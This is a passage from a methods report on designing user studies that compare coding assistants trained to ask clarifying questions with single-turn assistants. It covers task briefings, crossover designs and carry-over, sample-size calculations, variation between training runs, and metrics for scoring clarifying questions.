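| Own project | No customer task, since they bring work of their own | Very high, because tasks and tests differ for everyone | Very low |

With a demonstration, the researchers can be sure that the tests match the behaviour programmers saw. But a programmer who sees one example in which the shop's phone number takes precedence may conclude that the shop's customer number does too. The researchers can prevent this by showing enough examples to distinguish the rules, but those examples would be close to the hidden tests, and the programmer could type them into the chat.

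Giving programmers background knowledge produces more natural answers. The briefing might explain that relatives often share an email address, that shop staff confirm phone numbers at the till, and that each customer's lowest number is printed on their loyalty card. It could also say that the company's lawyer wants a refusal in either place to count, and that the company closed the accounts of everyone who hadn't ordered since the end of 2020. If the assistant asks which phone number to keep, the programmer can then work out the answer and give a reason, but without the question they may not remember that staff confirm numbers at the till until the wrong number appears in the output.

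Because two careful readers could still draw different conclusions from the briefing, researchers should give it to people outside the main study, ask them the five questions directly, and keep a rule only if nearly everyone gives the intended answer. Participants in the main study can answer the same questions after the session. If a programmer has forgotten the consent rule by then, a failed consent test is weak evidence about the assistant.

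Private notes offer the most control, but researchers have to decide how programmers should share them. Wu and colleagues told their writers to reveal what they knew gradually, which real users may not do. Revealing requirements on a fixed schedule may also miss the effect under study. Slinko and colleagues split 700 benchmark issues into three messages each and gave them to four models. This roughly doubled the cost of running the models but did not consistently change how many issues they solved. The researchers ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, but the result is a reason to let programmers decide when to share a requirement.

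Programmers know their own projects best and don't need an invented role when working on them, but the results are hard to check. *SWE-Together* started with 11,260 recorded sessions and could turn only 109 of them, just under 1 percent, into tasks with a verifiable outcome. Some of the rejected sessions were too short or contained no real coding work, but others depended on private credentials or live services. The paper also found that fixed tests could reject valid solutions or require behaviour the user never requested. Researchers who want participants to use their own projects would do better to run a separate study based on ratings and time.

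In their study of the Aporia editor extension, Kasibatla and colleagues had all the programmers work on the same conference website but deliberately left the tasks open. The programmers made their own decisions about, for example, who could see a paper's reviews. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules they thought it followed. The researchers compared these descriptions with the code and found that 4.7 percent of the described rules conflicted with it when programmers had used Aporia, compared with 12.1 percent when they had used the ordinary agent.

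This approach allows for each programmer's preferences, but it measures whether the programmer understands the finished code. Someone who accepted the assistant's guess about reviews and remembered it would count as a match. To check the code against what programmers originally wanted, researchers could have them choose the customer rules before the session and then run the tests for those choices. With three options per rule, they would need 15 tests instead of five. They should also mix the five questions with others about the company, so that programmers don't use the questionnaire as a checklist of what to tell the assistant.

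The briefing is probably the best compromise for a first study, because it allows the same hidden tests for everyone and gives programmers a reason for each answer.

### Matching tasks across the two assistants

In a crossover design, each programmer uses both assistants, so they need a different task for each. If the customer task went with one assistant and a harder task with the other, the assistant paired with the harder task could seem worse than it is. The two tasks should therefore have the same number of hidden requirements, and these should be about equally easy to guess. The briefings should be similar in length, and programmers in a pilot should take about as long to complete one task as the other.

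Even careful matching leaves some difference. The two tasks in Kasibatla and colleagues' study had the same website and time limit, but participants rated the effort at 1.79 for one and 2.21 for the other (p = 0.058). Each task should therefore appear equally often with each assistant. *CoLadder* describes doing this with a Latin square, a grid that spreads the combinations evenly across participants.

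Swapping tasks during the study can upset the balance of tasks between assistants. In *Reading Between the Lines*, programmers who didn't know the subject of their task received another at random. That did no harm in a study with a single assistant. When a study compares two, programmers might ask for a new task more often after a bad start with one of them, so researchers should check familiarity before assigning tasks.

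The untrained base model is the best choice for piloting difficulty. If researchers tried out twenty tasks with both trained assistants and kept the ten with the most interesting results, they could easily end up with the ones that suit their favourite. A pilot should answer three questions:

- Does the model nearly always succeed when the request contains every rule? Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that top models solved about 85 percent of the time within three attempts when they had full information. If a model fails even then, good questions can't rescue it.
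- Does it usually fail when it has only the opening request? If it passes half the time by guessing, there is little left for a conversation to improve.
- Do programmers finish some tasks with its help and fail others? A success rate between about 30 and 70 percent leaves room for either trained assistant to do better or worse.

The right task difficulty depends on the base model. A small model can merge two lists once it has the rules. For the strongest assistants of 2026, the same five rules might have to be part of a change to a large existing program, as in the demanding tasks of *SWE-INTERACT*.

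The tasks must also be new to both assistants. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied the missing facts from its own knowledge. A memorised task makes guessing look better than it is and shrinks the difference between the assistants. Researchers should write their own tasks, check that none closely duplicates a training task, and keep them off the public web until the last session ends.

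### Fully specified tasks as a control

As in the simulated checks, some sessions should begin with a complete request, so that the results show how much time needless questions waste.

The *Ambig-SWE* experiments show that vague tasks can be misleading when used alone. In one experiment, models received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask questions. When instructed to check that it had all the necessary information, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 91 percent of the shortened issues and 95 percent of the full ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 58 percent and 10 percent. Llama would look like the better collaborator if the experiment had used only shortened issues, because its unnecessary questions on full issues would not have been measured.

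The customer task can serve both purposes. Some programmers would start with the 31-word request and others with a version that states all five rules, and the same tests would grade both. No programmer should do both versions, because the complete one reveals the rules that the short one leaves out.

A specification is complete if a competent engineer could learn from it everything relevant that the hidden tests require, without being told how to structure the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) applies this standard and accepts a specification only if three models from different families all agree that it qualifies. But the models could see the hidden tests, so they may have read more into an unclear sentence than someone who had not seen them would. A stricter check is to have a programmer who has never seen the tests write the function from the specification, then find out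 whether any failure comes from the code or from the wording.

The share of fully specified tasks should depend on whose work the study is meant to represent. In the JetBrains data, 50.9 percent of sessions had only one user message. Some of those messages were surely vague, and some developers may have given up, but in many cases one request may have been enough. Using fully specified tasks in a third of the study's sessions would be a reasonable start. Researchers should report results for the two kinds of task separately, so that a team whose requests are usually detailed can give more weight to the results for fully specified tasks.

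## Assigning programmers to assistants and deciding how many are needed

Researchers can give each programmer one assistant for the whole study, have each programmer use both assistants on different tasks (a crossover design), or show replies from both at every turn and let the programmer pick one. A crossover needs the fewest programmers, but what people learn from one assistant can change how they use the other. Picking between replies produces many comparisons quickly, but it can't show which assistant leads to working code.

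### One assistant per programmer

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a good template for the simplest design, although the models it tested are now outdated. The researchers built a code editor that runs in a web browser and used it to compare seven language models from the CodeLlama and GPT families.

Programmers worked without AI, with autocomplete from one of three models, or with a chat panel that ran one of four models. Each person stayed in one condition because the session lasted only 35 minutes and the researchers didn't want participants to switch between tools. The final sample had 243 people, with about 25 to 35 programmers per model and 39 without AI.

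The 17 tasks included interview-style problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code. The researchers divided them into five overlapping sets and gave each programmer one set at random. The models didn't see the task description unless the programmer typed it in, so the description stood in for the programmer's private intention. A task counted as complete when the code passed private tests, and programmers could skip a task after ten minutes.

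Programmers without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04), those with CodeLlama-34b 64 seconds less (p = 0.12) and those with GPT-4o 60 seconds less (p = 0.10). Those with CodeLlama-7b, the smallest model, took about 10 seconds more. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between any conditions. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the session was too short to show a difference, since people finished only 3.6 tasks on average. The small groups probably mattered too, because with about 30 programmers per arm, only a very large difference in success would have been statistically significant.

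A better benchmark score didn't reliably mean faster work. Programmers finished tasks 22.8 percent faster with the chat version of CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, although the larger model scored only 19 percent higher on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, but programmers were only 8.3 percent faster with it, and the interval ran from 11.2 percent slower to 24.6 percent faster.

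Programmers' preferences were also a poor guide to which model helped them more. They accepted 5 percent of the autocomplete suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9 percent of those from CodeLlama-7b, even though they worked faster with CodeLlama-34b.

A study of multi-turn collaborative training should recruit for all arms over the same period. Mozannar and colleagues added the GPT-4o arm later, when OpenAI released the model, so its users weren't part of the random assignment. A difference between their results and those of the other arms could come from the model, the date or the people who happened to sign up.

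The researchers also recruited 263 people and then removed those who had completed no task or had written no code for 15 minutes. But an assistant can be the reason someone completes nothing. If one assistant confused ten programmers so badly that they gave up, removing them would make that assistant look better. Researchers should screen people before assigning them, and then include everyone they assigned in the analysis.

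### Screening programmers and balancing the arms

Mozannar and colleagues screened people with a simple Python question. In 2026 any coding assistant can answer such a question, so a correct answer shows little about the applicant. A better screen is a short timed exercise in the study's own editor, with the assistant and pasting disabled. For example, applicants could find the bug in a twenty-line function, fix it and explain in a sentence what was wrong. They could still retype an answer from a second screen, but a brief video call with a random sample of applicants would catch some of those who do.

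Unless a study forbids outside tools, a programmer who dislikes the assigned assistant may quietly finish the task with a better one. Mozannar and colleagues told participants not to use outside resources and blocked them from pasting outside text into the editor.

Screening also determines whom the results apply to. In RealHumanEval, 80 percent of participants were students and 11 percent worked in software development. Students may welcome a question that an experienced developer finds obvious. Experienced developers may also mention edge cases in their first message, which leaves the assistant less to ask.

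Random assignment evens out differences in skill on average, but a particular draw can still put most of the experts in one arm. To prevent this, researchers can group programmers by their score on the screening exercise and randomise within each group. In every block of four programmers from the same group, two get the multi-turn assistant and two get the single-turn one, in shuffled order. Software should keep the assignment list hidden from recruiters, because a recruiter who knows which assistant comes next could hold back a promising candidate until the assistant they favour comes up.

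Experience with AI is worth balancing too. In RealHumanEval, 66 percent of participants used AI for coding at least once a week and 11 percent had never used it. People who work with assistants every day have probably learned to write fuller requests, so they may benefit less from an assistant that asks questions.

### Giving each programmer both assistants

Programmers differ greatly in skill, and if each uses only one assistant, those differences add noise to the comparison. In a crossover design, each programmer uses both assistants, which removes much of that noise because each programmer's results are compared with their own. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) found that 55 percent of the software experiments with human participants in leading journals and conferences from 2012 to 2014 used this design.

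The order in which programmers use the assistants matters, because people get better with practice and worse when they are tired. If everyone used the single-turn assistant first, practice would favour the multi-turn one. Counterbalancing uses every order equally often, so that these effects apply equally to both assistants. The order of the tasks needs counterbalancing too, which gives four groups. The second task here, about unpaid invoices, is invented.

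| Group | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-turn assistant, customer task | Single-turn assistant, invoice task |
| 2 | Single-turn assistant, customer task | Multi-turn assistant, invoice task |
| 3 | Multi-turn assistant, invoice task | Single-turn assistant, customer task |
| 4 | Single-turn assistant, invoice task | Multi-turn assistant, customer task |

Participants may also talk to each other between sessions. A programmer in group 1 could tell a friend in group 3 about the customer task before the friend reaches it. Holding both sessions on the same day, or recruiting people who don't know each other, makes this less likely.

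Counterbalancing stops practice and fatigue from favouring one treatment, but they still change the measurements, so the analysis has to include them. Many researchers assume that counterbalancing is enough. A later review with the same main title, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), explains this problem and covers 67 crossover experiments, with a median of 21 participants. All came from papers that cite the 2016 guidelines, yet only about 36 percent modelled practice or fatigue properly.

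### What programmers carry over from the first assistant

Counterbalancing can't correct for carry-over, where using the first assistant changes how a programmer works with the second. Vegas and colleagues give the example of an experiment comparing writing tests before the code with writing them after. Programmers who start with the test-first method may keep thinking about test cases when they should be using the other method.

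Multi-turn collaborative training makes carry-over especially likely. Suppose the multi-turn assistant asks, during the customer task, which records count as the same customer and which phone number to keep. The programmer learns from these questions what to tell an assistant, and states the matching rules in the opening message to the single-turn assistant on the invoice task. The single-turn assistant then does well partly because the programmer used the multi-turn assistant first.

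In an invented example, programmers with no earlier experience succeed on 60 percent of tasks with the multi-turn assistant and 50 percent with the single-turn one. Practice adds 5 points to their success rate with whichever assistant they use second. Using the multi-turn assistant first adds another 4 points when they move to the single-turn one.

| Order | Success on first tasks (%) | Success on second tasks (%) |
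|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, then single-turn | 60 | 59 |
| Single-turn, then multi-turn | 50 | 65 |

The multi-turn assistant averages 62.5 percent and the single-turn one 54.5 percent, so the gap measured in the crossover is 8 points instead of the true 10. Practice raised both averages equally, so it did not change the gap. Carry-over raised only the single-turn average, which reduced the gap by half the size of the carry-over effect. Adding programmers would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10.

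The bias can also go the other way. Programmers who start with an assistant that guesses may learn to distrust generated code and check it carefully, which would make the multi-turn assistant look better when they switch to it. Only the difference between the two carry-over effects distorts the comparison.

Medical researchers often put a washout period between treatments to let the first drug leave the body, but sometimes they can't. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) discusses an HIV prevention trial that had no treatment-free gap because withholding an effective drug from people at risk would have been unethical. In software research, the obstacle is that people don't unlearn a technique at will. Only three of the 67 experiments in the review by Frattini and colleagues had a washout period, and the two with a stated length used 30 minutes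 and one day. A day's break gets rid of tiredness, but it probably doesn't undo the habit of writing fuller requests.

A bad first experience can also make people quit. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015), which covers website tests, gives the extreme example of a new version with a bug so severe that users don't return for the second period. If programmers quit more often after a frustrating first session with one assistant, the groups that remain for the second session are no longer comparable.

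Testing for carry-over after a crossover with only two orders is inconclusive, because Vegas and colleagues point out that this design can't separate carry-over from a change in how much an assistant helps over time. In the table above, the gap shrinks from 10 points on the first tasks to 6 on the second. Carry-over could explain this, but so could the multi-turn assistant helping less once programmers had warmed up.

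A crossover study can measure carry-over if some programmers use the same assistant in both periods. Suppose programmers who used the single-turn assistant twice succeeded on 55 percent of the second tasks, while those who switched to it from the multi-turn assistant succeeded on 59 percent. The 4-point difference is the carry-over. Detecting it takes a large sample because the two groups contain different people. Programmers who never switch also don't provide the within-person comparison that makes a crossover efficient.

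The standard procedure was once to test for carry-over and keep only the first period's data if the test was significant. Vegas and colleagues consider such tests untrustworthy because they can miss real carry-over or find it where there is none. They cite an analysis of 324 two-treatment crossover studies that found significant carry-over in 37 for one outcome and 34 for another, when chance alone would have produced about 32. These results are reassuring about those studies but provide little evidence about a treatment that consists partly of teaching people what to mention.

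Giving each programmer one assistant is safer for the main comparison. Researchers can still get some of the benefits of a crossover by inviting everyone back afterwards to try the other assistant. The first part then compares the assistants without carryover from one to the other, and the second shows which one programmers prefer after using both and how their requests have changed. The researchers need to commit in advance to basing their main result on the first part.

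### Choosing between two replies at every turn

The conversation would continue from the chosen reply, as in the writing study by Suh and colleagues, so both assistants would usually contribute to the final code.

In the customer task, for example, the programmer sends the opening request. The multi-turn assistant asks how to recognise the same customer in both lists, while the single-turn assistant writes a function that matches people by email alone. The programmer picks the function because it looks like progress. Both assistants then continue from it, so the multi-turn assistant has to build on the single-turn assistant's guess that matching by email is enough.

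The single-turn assistant also benefits from questions it didn't ask. The programmer has read the rejected question and may answer it in the next message by adding that the postcodes must also match. So carry-over can occur at every turn here, rather than once as in a crossover.

Suppose a session lasts five turns and the final code passes every hidden test. If the programmer is equally likely to choose either assistant's reply at each turn, the chance that one particular assistant wrote all five chosen replies is 1 in 32. In almost all the other conversations, both assistants contributed to the success. Analysing only the conversations where one assistant wrote every chosen reply would overstate its success rate, because programmers choose the same assistant every time mainly when its replies are working well.

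Time has the same problem, since programmers read two replies every turn. Side-by-side choices are still an easy way to learn which reply programmers prefer at a given moment, for example in a pilot. But the acceptance rates in RealHumanEval show that programmers don't always perform best with the assistant they prefer.

### How large a difference to expect

The number of programmers needed depends mostly on how small a difference the study should be able to detect. None of the earlier user studies made this comparison, so researchers have to estimate the likely difference from other evidence. A recent natural experiment gives some reason to expect a modest one.

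Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to study whether the stronger model had helped developers finish more work.

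The data came from public pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which becomes part of the project when merged. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua compared how each group's merge rate changed when access ended and when it returned, so that anything affecting all developers on a given day would cancel out.

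Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.4 to 4.3). Not everyone with access used the model, and after access returned, only 27 percent of the group's pull requests named it. For pull requests that used it, the estimated gain was 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at five other upgrades that year, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

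These results don't predict what a study of multi-turn training would find. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are different products that may differ in size, training data, speed and usage limits, whereas the two assistants in a training study share a base model and differ in one part of their training. The benchmark on which Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 score differently mainly tests whether a model can solve a problem, not whether it can find out what a programmer wants. Developers also chose their own work, and Hua suspects most of it was already easy enough for the older model.

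The merge rate is an even bigger difference. Before the release, the Fable 5 group's merge rate was already 92.7 percent, so no model could have raised it by more than about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author did the merging in 95 percent of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied in the end, but it doesn't distinguish an assistant that asked five good questions from one that made five wrong guesses the developer had to correct.

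Still, an 11-point lead on a benchmark produced at most a small change in the merge rate, so researchers planning a study shouldn't assume that a difference in simulation will carry over to real work. They also need an outcome with more room to improve than the merge rate had.

### Calculating the number of programmers

Assume that programmers succeed on 50 percent of tasks with the single-turn assistant and 60 percent with the multi-turn one. Both figures are assumptions, and the ten-point gap is a hopeful one. In simulated conversations, the best multi-turn assistant of Suh and colleagues scored at most 2.2 points out of 100 higher than their single-turn one. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If every session were independent of the others, the number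 needed in each arm would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 385 sessions per arm.

Recruiting 385 people for one task each would be wasteful, because every one of them needs screening and an introduction to the editor. But four sessions by the same person provide less information than four by different people, since a strong programmer tends to succeed in all of them. If $k$ is the number of tasks per programmer and $\rho$ is the correlation between one programmer's results, the number of programmers per arm is

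$$N = \frac{n\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

With four tasks per programmer and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the study needs 385 × 1.6 / 4 = 154 programmers per arm, or 308 in total, who would complete 1,232 sessions. Assuming a tenth of them drop out, the researchers should recruit about 172 per arm.

The correlation of 0.2 has some support. *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, 2021) calculated it for 35 software engineering experiments and got overall estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the method. The researchers had expected a higher correlation, because managers generally believe that skill differences between programmers are large and lasting, and the correlation in repeated psychological tests often reaches 0.7. Toy tasks or too little training may explain the low values. A study with realistic tasks could therefore see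 a higher correlation, and at 0.3 the requirement rises from 154 to 183 per arm.

The correlation also determines how much a crossover reduces the number of programmers needed. If each programmer does two tasks with each assistant and the correlation is 0.2, detecting the same ten-point difference requires 770 × (1 − 0.2) / 4 = 154 programmers in total, half as many as the other design. At a correlation of 0.7, a crossover would need 58 programmers and the other design 598. So with the low correlations that Kitchenham and colleagues found, a crossover reduces the number much less than its reputation suggests. The calculation also assumes that there is no carry-over and that the multi-turn assistant helps everyone about equally.

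The next table keeps the other assumptions and varies only the success rate with the multi-turn assistant.

| Success rates (%) | Independent sessions per arm | Programmers per arm, one assistant each | Programmers in total, crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 70 | 91 | 37 | 37 |
| 50 and 65 | 167 | 67 | 67 |
| 50 and 60 | 385 | 154 | 154 |
| 50 and 55 | 1,562 | 625 | 625 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many programmers. Detecting a gap of 1.4 points, the size of the Fable 5 estimate, would take about 8,000 per arm. RealHumanEval had about 30 programmers per model, which on these assumptions would be enough to detect a gap of about 22 points.

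Doubling the number of tasks per programmer from four to eight reduces recruitment for the ten-point comparison by only a quarter, from 154 programmers per arm to 116. The extra hours may also tire programmers and lead to missing data.

It is better to spread the sessions over more tasks. If all 308 programmers did the same four tasks, the study would measure the difference on those tasks very precisely, but a single task that happened to suit the multi-turn assistant could account for much of the result. Researchers could instead write sixteen tasks and give each programmer a random four, with every task appearing equally often in both arms. Mozannar and colleagues used 17 tasks to have variety while still collecting enough sessions on each.

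### Why one training run per assistant is not enough

The calculation so far leaves out variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models because chance affects, for example, the order of the tasks and what the simulated user says. One of these models may be a better collaborator than the other.

If researchers train each assistant only once, every programmer in a study arm works with the same model, which may by chance be better or worse than its training method usually produces. Recruiting more programmers gives a more precise estimate of how useful that model is, but doesn't show whether the method usually produces models as good.

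Assume that runs of the same recipe differ in their true success rates with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. This is purely an assumption, chosen to show the size of the problem. With $r$ runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the recipes can't fall below

$$3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

however many programmers take part. That is 4.2 points with one run per arm and 2.4 points with three. To have 80 percent power for a ten-point difference, the total standard error has to be about 3.6 points. One run per arm can never achieve that.

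| Training runs per arm | Lowest possible standard error (points) | Programmers per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 3.0 | About 520 |
| 3 | 2.4 | About 290 |
| 5 | 1.9 | About 215 |
| 10 | 1.3 | About 180 |

These figures apply when each programmer uses one assistant on four tasks and the researchers already know that the standard deviation is 3 points. If the researchers had to estimate it from six runs, the estimate would be rough, and the study would need more runs or more programmers than the table shows.

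Ignoring variation between training runs leads to more false positives. Suppose two recipes are equally good, and researchers train one model with each and recruit 154 programmers per arm. A standard analysis would find a significant difference about 21 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent, because a lucky training run would look like a better recipe.

With three runs per arm, the software should randomly assign equal numbers of programmers to each of the six models. The study should include every run, even those that look disappointing in simulation. Dropping one recipe's worst run would bias the comparison in that recipe's favour, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

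Before recruiting anyone, researchers can replace the assumed 3 points with a better guess by testing the model from each run on the same tasks with a simulated user and comparing the success rates. The spread with real programmers could be larger or smaller, but a guess based on six actual models is better than none. If the runs differ by only one point, the floor with a single run per arm falls to 1.4 points, and extra runs matter much less.

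Whether to pay for more training runs or more programmers depends on the model. For a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, another run may well be cheaper than recruiting another hundred programmers, but for a frontier model it could cost far more than the whole user study. A company that has already trained two assistants and only wants to decide which to release needs just one run of each, as long as it presents the result as a comparison of the two models and not of the training methods.

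## Measuring task success, clarification and effort

The study's main outcome should be whether a session's final code passes every hidden test within the time limit. Researchers need to write down that definition before the first session and treat all other measures as secondary. If they compared two equally good assistants on ten independent measures and reported any significant difference, they would have at least one to report about 40 percent of the time.

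An assistant also can't do better on hidden tests just by producing more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that earlier field studies of AI tools counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. A tool can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In their trial, run by the research organisation METR, developers who could use AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected work but took longer to finish.

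A session ends when the programmer submits the code or when time runs out. If time runs out, the software submits whatever is in the editor. If the programmer leaves before either happens, the session counts as a failure. This will sometimes penalise an assistant for an unrelated interruption, but such interruptions are equally common in both arms, whereas frustration may be more common in one. In a later experiment, METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. An analysis of finished tasks alone would have missed this. Researchers can replace sessions interrupted by server outages, as long as the software decides what counts as an outage by the same rule in both arms.

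### Partial credit and correct code that fails a test

In the customer task, a function that follows four of the five hidden rules counts as a failure, just like one that crashes. This scoring is reasonable for a company that needs correct records, but it ignores partial success, so researchers should also report the share of hidden requirements that each final program meets.

This share shouldn't replace the main outcome. Suppose half the sessions with one assistant meet all five requirements and the other half meet only one, while every session with a second assistant meets three. Both average 60 percent, but the first assistant leads to working code half the time and the second never does. An average also weights the rules about customer numbers and marketing consent equally, although breaking the consent rule could mean emailing people who had refused. And a misspelt variable name can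 stop the program from running and fail all five tests, even if the assistant understood every rule. Separate tests of the behaviour stated in the request would help identify those cases.

Even carefully checked tests may reject code that does what the programmer wanted, for example by requiring alphabetical order. When this happens, the researchers should correct the test and rerun it on every session in both arms. To find faulty tests, a blinded reader should review the failed programs and a sample of those that passed, because tests can also accept bad code.

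A session is harder to score when the programmer misremembers the briefing and tells the assistant to keep the website's phone number. The assistant obeys and the test fails. The session should still count as a failure in the main result, because changing the test for that session alone would make success mean something different from one programmer to the next. A secondary analysis can leave out any rule the programmer got wrong in the questionnaire afterwards.

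### Counting useful questions

The tests show whether a session succeeded, but not whether the assistant's questions contributed. An early benchmark, *HumanEvalComm* (2024), measured a model's communication rate, the share of its replies that contained no code. A model that answered everything with "Can you tell me more?" would score 100 percent, so the benchmark also used a language model to label each reply's questions as good, fair or bad, where "good" meant they helped recover all the missing information. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports a communication rate of 63.6 percent and a good question rate of 51.9 percent for its fine-tuned model. But one label per reply can't show which requirements the questions missed, and the definition of "good" doesn't penalize extra questions.

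Counting questions and requirements separately is clearer. Suppose a programmer sends the short request from the customer task, which has five hidden requirements, and the assistant asks four questions. The first is how to recognise the same customer in both lists, and the programmer says that email and postcode must match. The second is which phone number to keep, and the programmer says the shop's. The third is whether to return a single list, which the request already states. The fourth is which answer counts when the lists disagree about marketing consent, and the programmer replies, "Whatever is standard."

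Three of the four questions are useful, a share of 3/4. They cover three of the five hidden requirements, a share of 3/5. But the assistant got a usable answer about only two of the requirements, so the share resolved is 2/5.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of questions that target a hidden requirement | 3/4 |
| Coverage | Share of hidden requirements that the assistant asks about | 3/5 |
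| Resolution | Share of hidden requirements for which a question gets a usable answer | 2/5 |
| Answerability | Share of questions that someone who has read the briefing could answer | 4/4 |
| Redundancy | Share of questions already answered in the request, project or conversation | 1/4 |
| Timing | How much work the assistant does between the point when it could notice a gap and its question | All four questions come before any code |
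| Needless questions | Questions per session on fully specified tasks that the specification already answers | Measured in other sessions |

Benchmarks with simulated users usually don't need the third measure. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, a question that targets a gap always gets the stored answer, so asking about a requirement resolves it. Real programmers may forget a requirement, misread the question or not give a clear answer. This programmer could have answered the consent question, because the briefing mentions the lawyer's view, but didn't make the connection. If many programmers give vague answers to one assistant and clear answers to the other, the wording of the questions may be the reason.

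Trinh and colleagues combine precision and coverage into one score, Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

The example scores 0.67. An assistant that asked 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps would score 0.145, so the formula penalizes asking too many questions. However, a combined score doesn't show how an assistant fails. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had almost the same precision (54 and 55 percent), but Opus covered 61 percent of the gaps and Codex 14 percent. Opus completed 39 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 5 percent for Codex. On software tasks, Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 of four models but completed the most tasks, although no model completed 10 percent. Researchers should report precision and coverage separately, and should not use either as a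 substitute for testing whether the code works.

Timing is also difficult to reduce to a number. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) contains 419 programming problems with one to three facts removed from each, and it gives more credit for important questions asked early:

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

$n$ is the number of turns before the assistant stops asking, $K$ is the number of missing facts, and $h_i$ is 1 if the question at turn $i$ targets a fact not yet covered and 0 otherwise. With one question per turn, the customer example scores 0.80. If the redundant question had come first, it would score 0.61. But an assistant that asked one good question and then guessed the other four rules would get a perfect 1, because the denominator counts only the turns it used. TKQR therefore means little without the benchmark's second measure,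 which covers stopping after too few or too many rounds.

Early questions aren't always better. In the customer project, an assistant may not realise that relatives share an email address until it opens the sample records. A question is well timed if the assistant asks it then, even on the third turn, but not if it first writes 200 lines that the answer will make useless.

Results on *ClarifyCodeBench* also show that models that ask better questions don't always write better code. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a TKQR of 0.30 and solved 39.1 percent of the ambiguous problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly as many (38.2 percent) with a TKQR of only 0.12. GPT-4o asked better questions than Sonnet but solved 27.2 percent. Differences in basic coding skill probably explain part of this, but an assistant can also guess correctly what the user wants, or ask a good question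 and fail to use the answer.

A list of hidden requirements doesn't cover every question worth asking. *ClarifyCodeBench* replies to any unlisted question that there is no ambiguity, but a programmer might welcome a question such as "Will these lists ever be too large to fit in memory?" Raters need a separate label for sensible questions that aren't on the list. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing which questions to ask, describes questions that annoy developers as those that the requirements or earlier conversation already answer, and those unrelated to the task.

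Some sessions will contain no questions, which leaves their precision undefined. The simplest solution is to pool the questions from all sessions in an arm before dividing, and to report how many sessions had none. On fully specified tasks, researchers should report both the average number of needless questions per session and the share of sessions with at least one, since a few sessions with ten needless questions each can produce the same average as many sessions with one each.

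It also helps to record whether the programmer volunteered each requirement in the opening message, gave it in answer to a question, added it after seeing wrong output, or never mentioned it. An assistant shouldn't lose credit for not asking about a requirement the programmer has already stated, and when a requirement emerges only after wrong output, somebody has already lost time.

### How raters label a conversation

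Raters have to decide whether a question like "How should I handle duplicates?" targets the matching rule, the phone rule or neither. To do this, they need the request, the briefing, the list of hidden requirements and the conversation up to that question. They should not know which assistant asked it or whether the final code passed, because a question can look wiser to someone who knows the session went well. The software should mix questions from both arms and show them in random order.

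Written rules prevent many disagreements between raters. Raters should count a sentence that asks about two things as two questions. Otherwise, an assistant could appear to ask less by packing more into each sentence. The rules also have to cover statements such as "I'll keep the shop's phone number unless you object", which invite an answer without asking for one. These should probably have a separate label, since a programmer can easily overlook them.

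Two raters can draft the rules on pilot conversations. In *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, two team members sorted missing information into categories. They labelled the first 30 bug reports separately, then compared their labels and settled the differences before continuing. In the main study, both raters should label the same conversations independently, and the researchers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their labels. A third person can then settle the disagreements.

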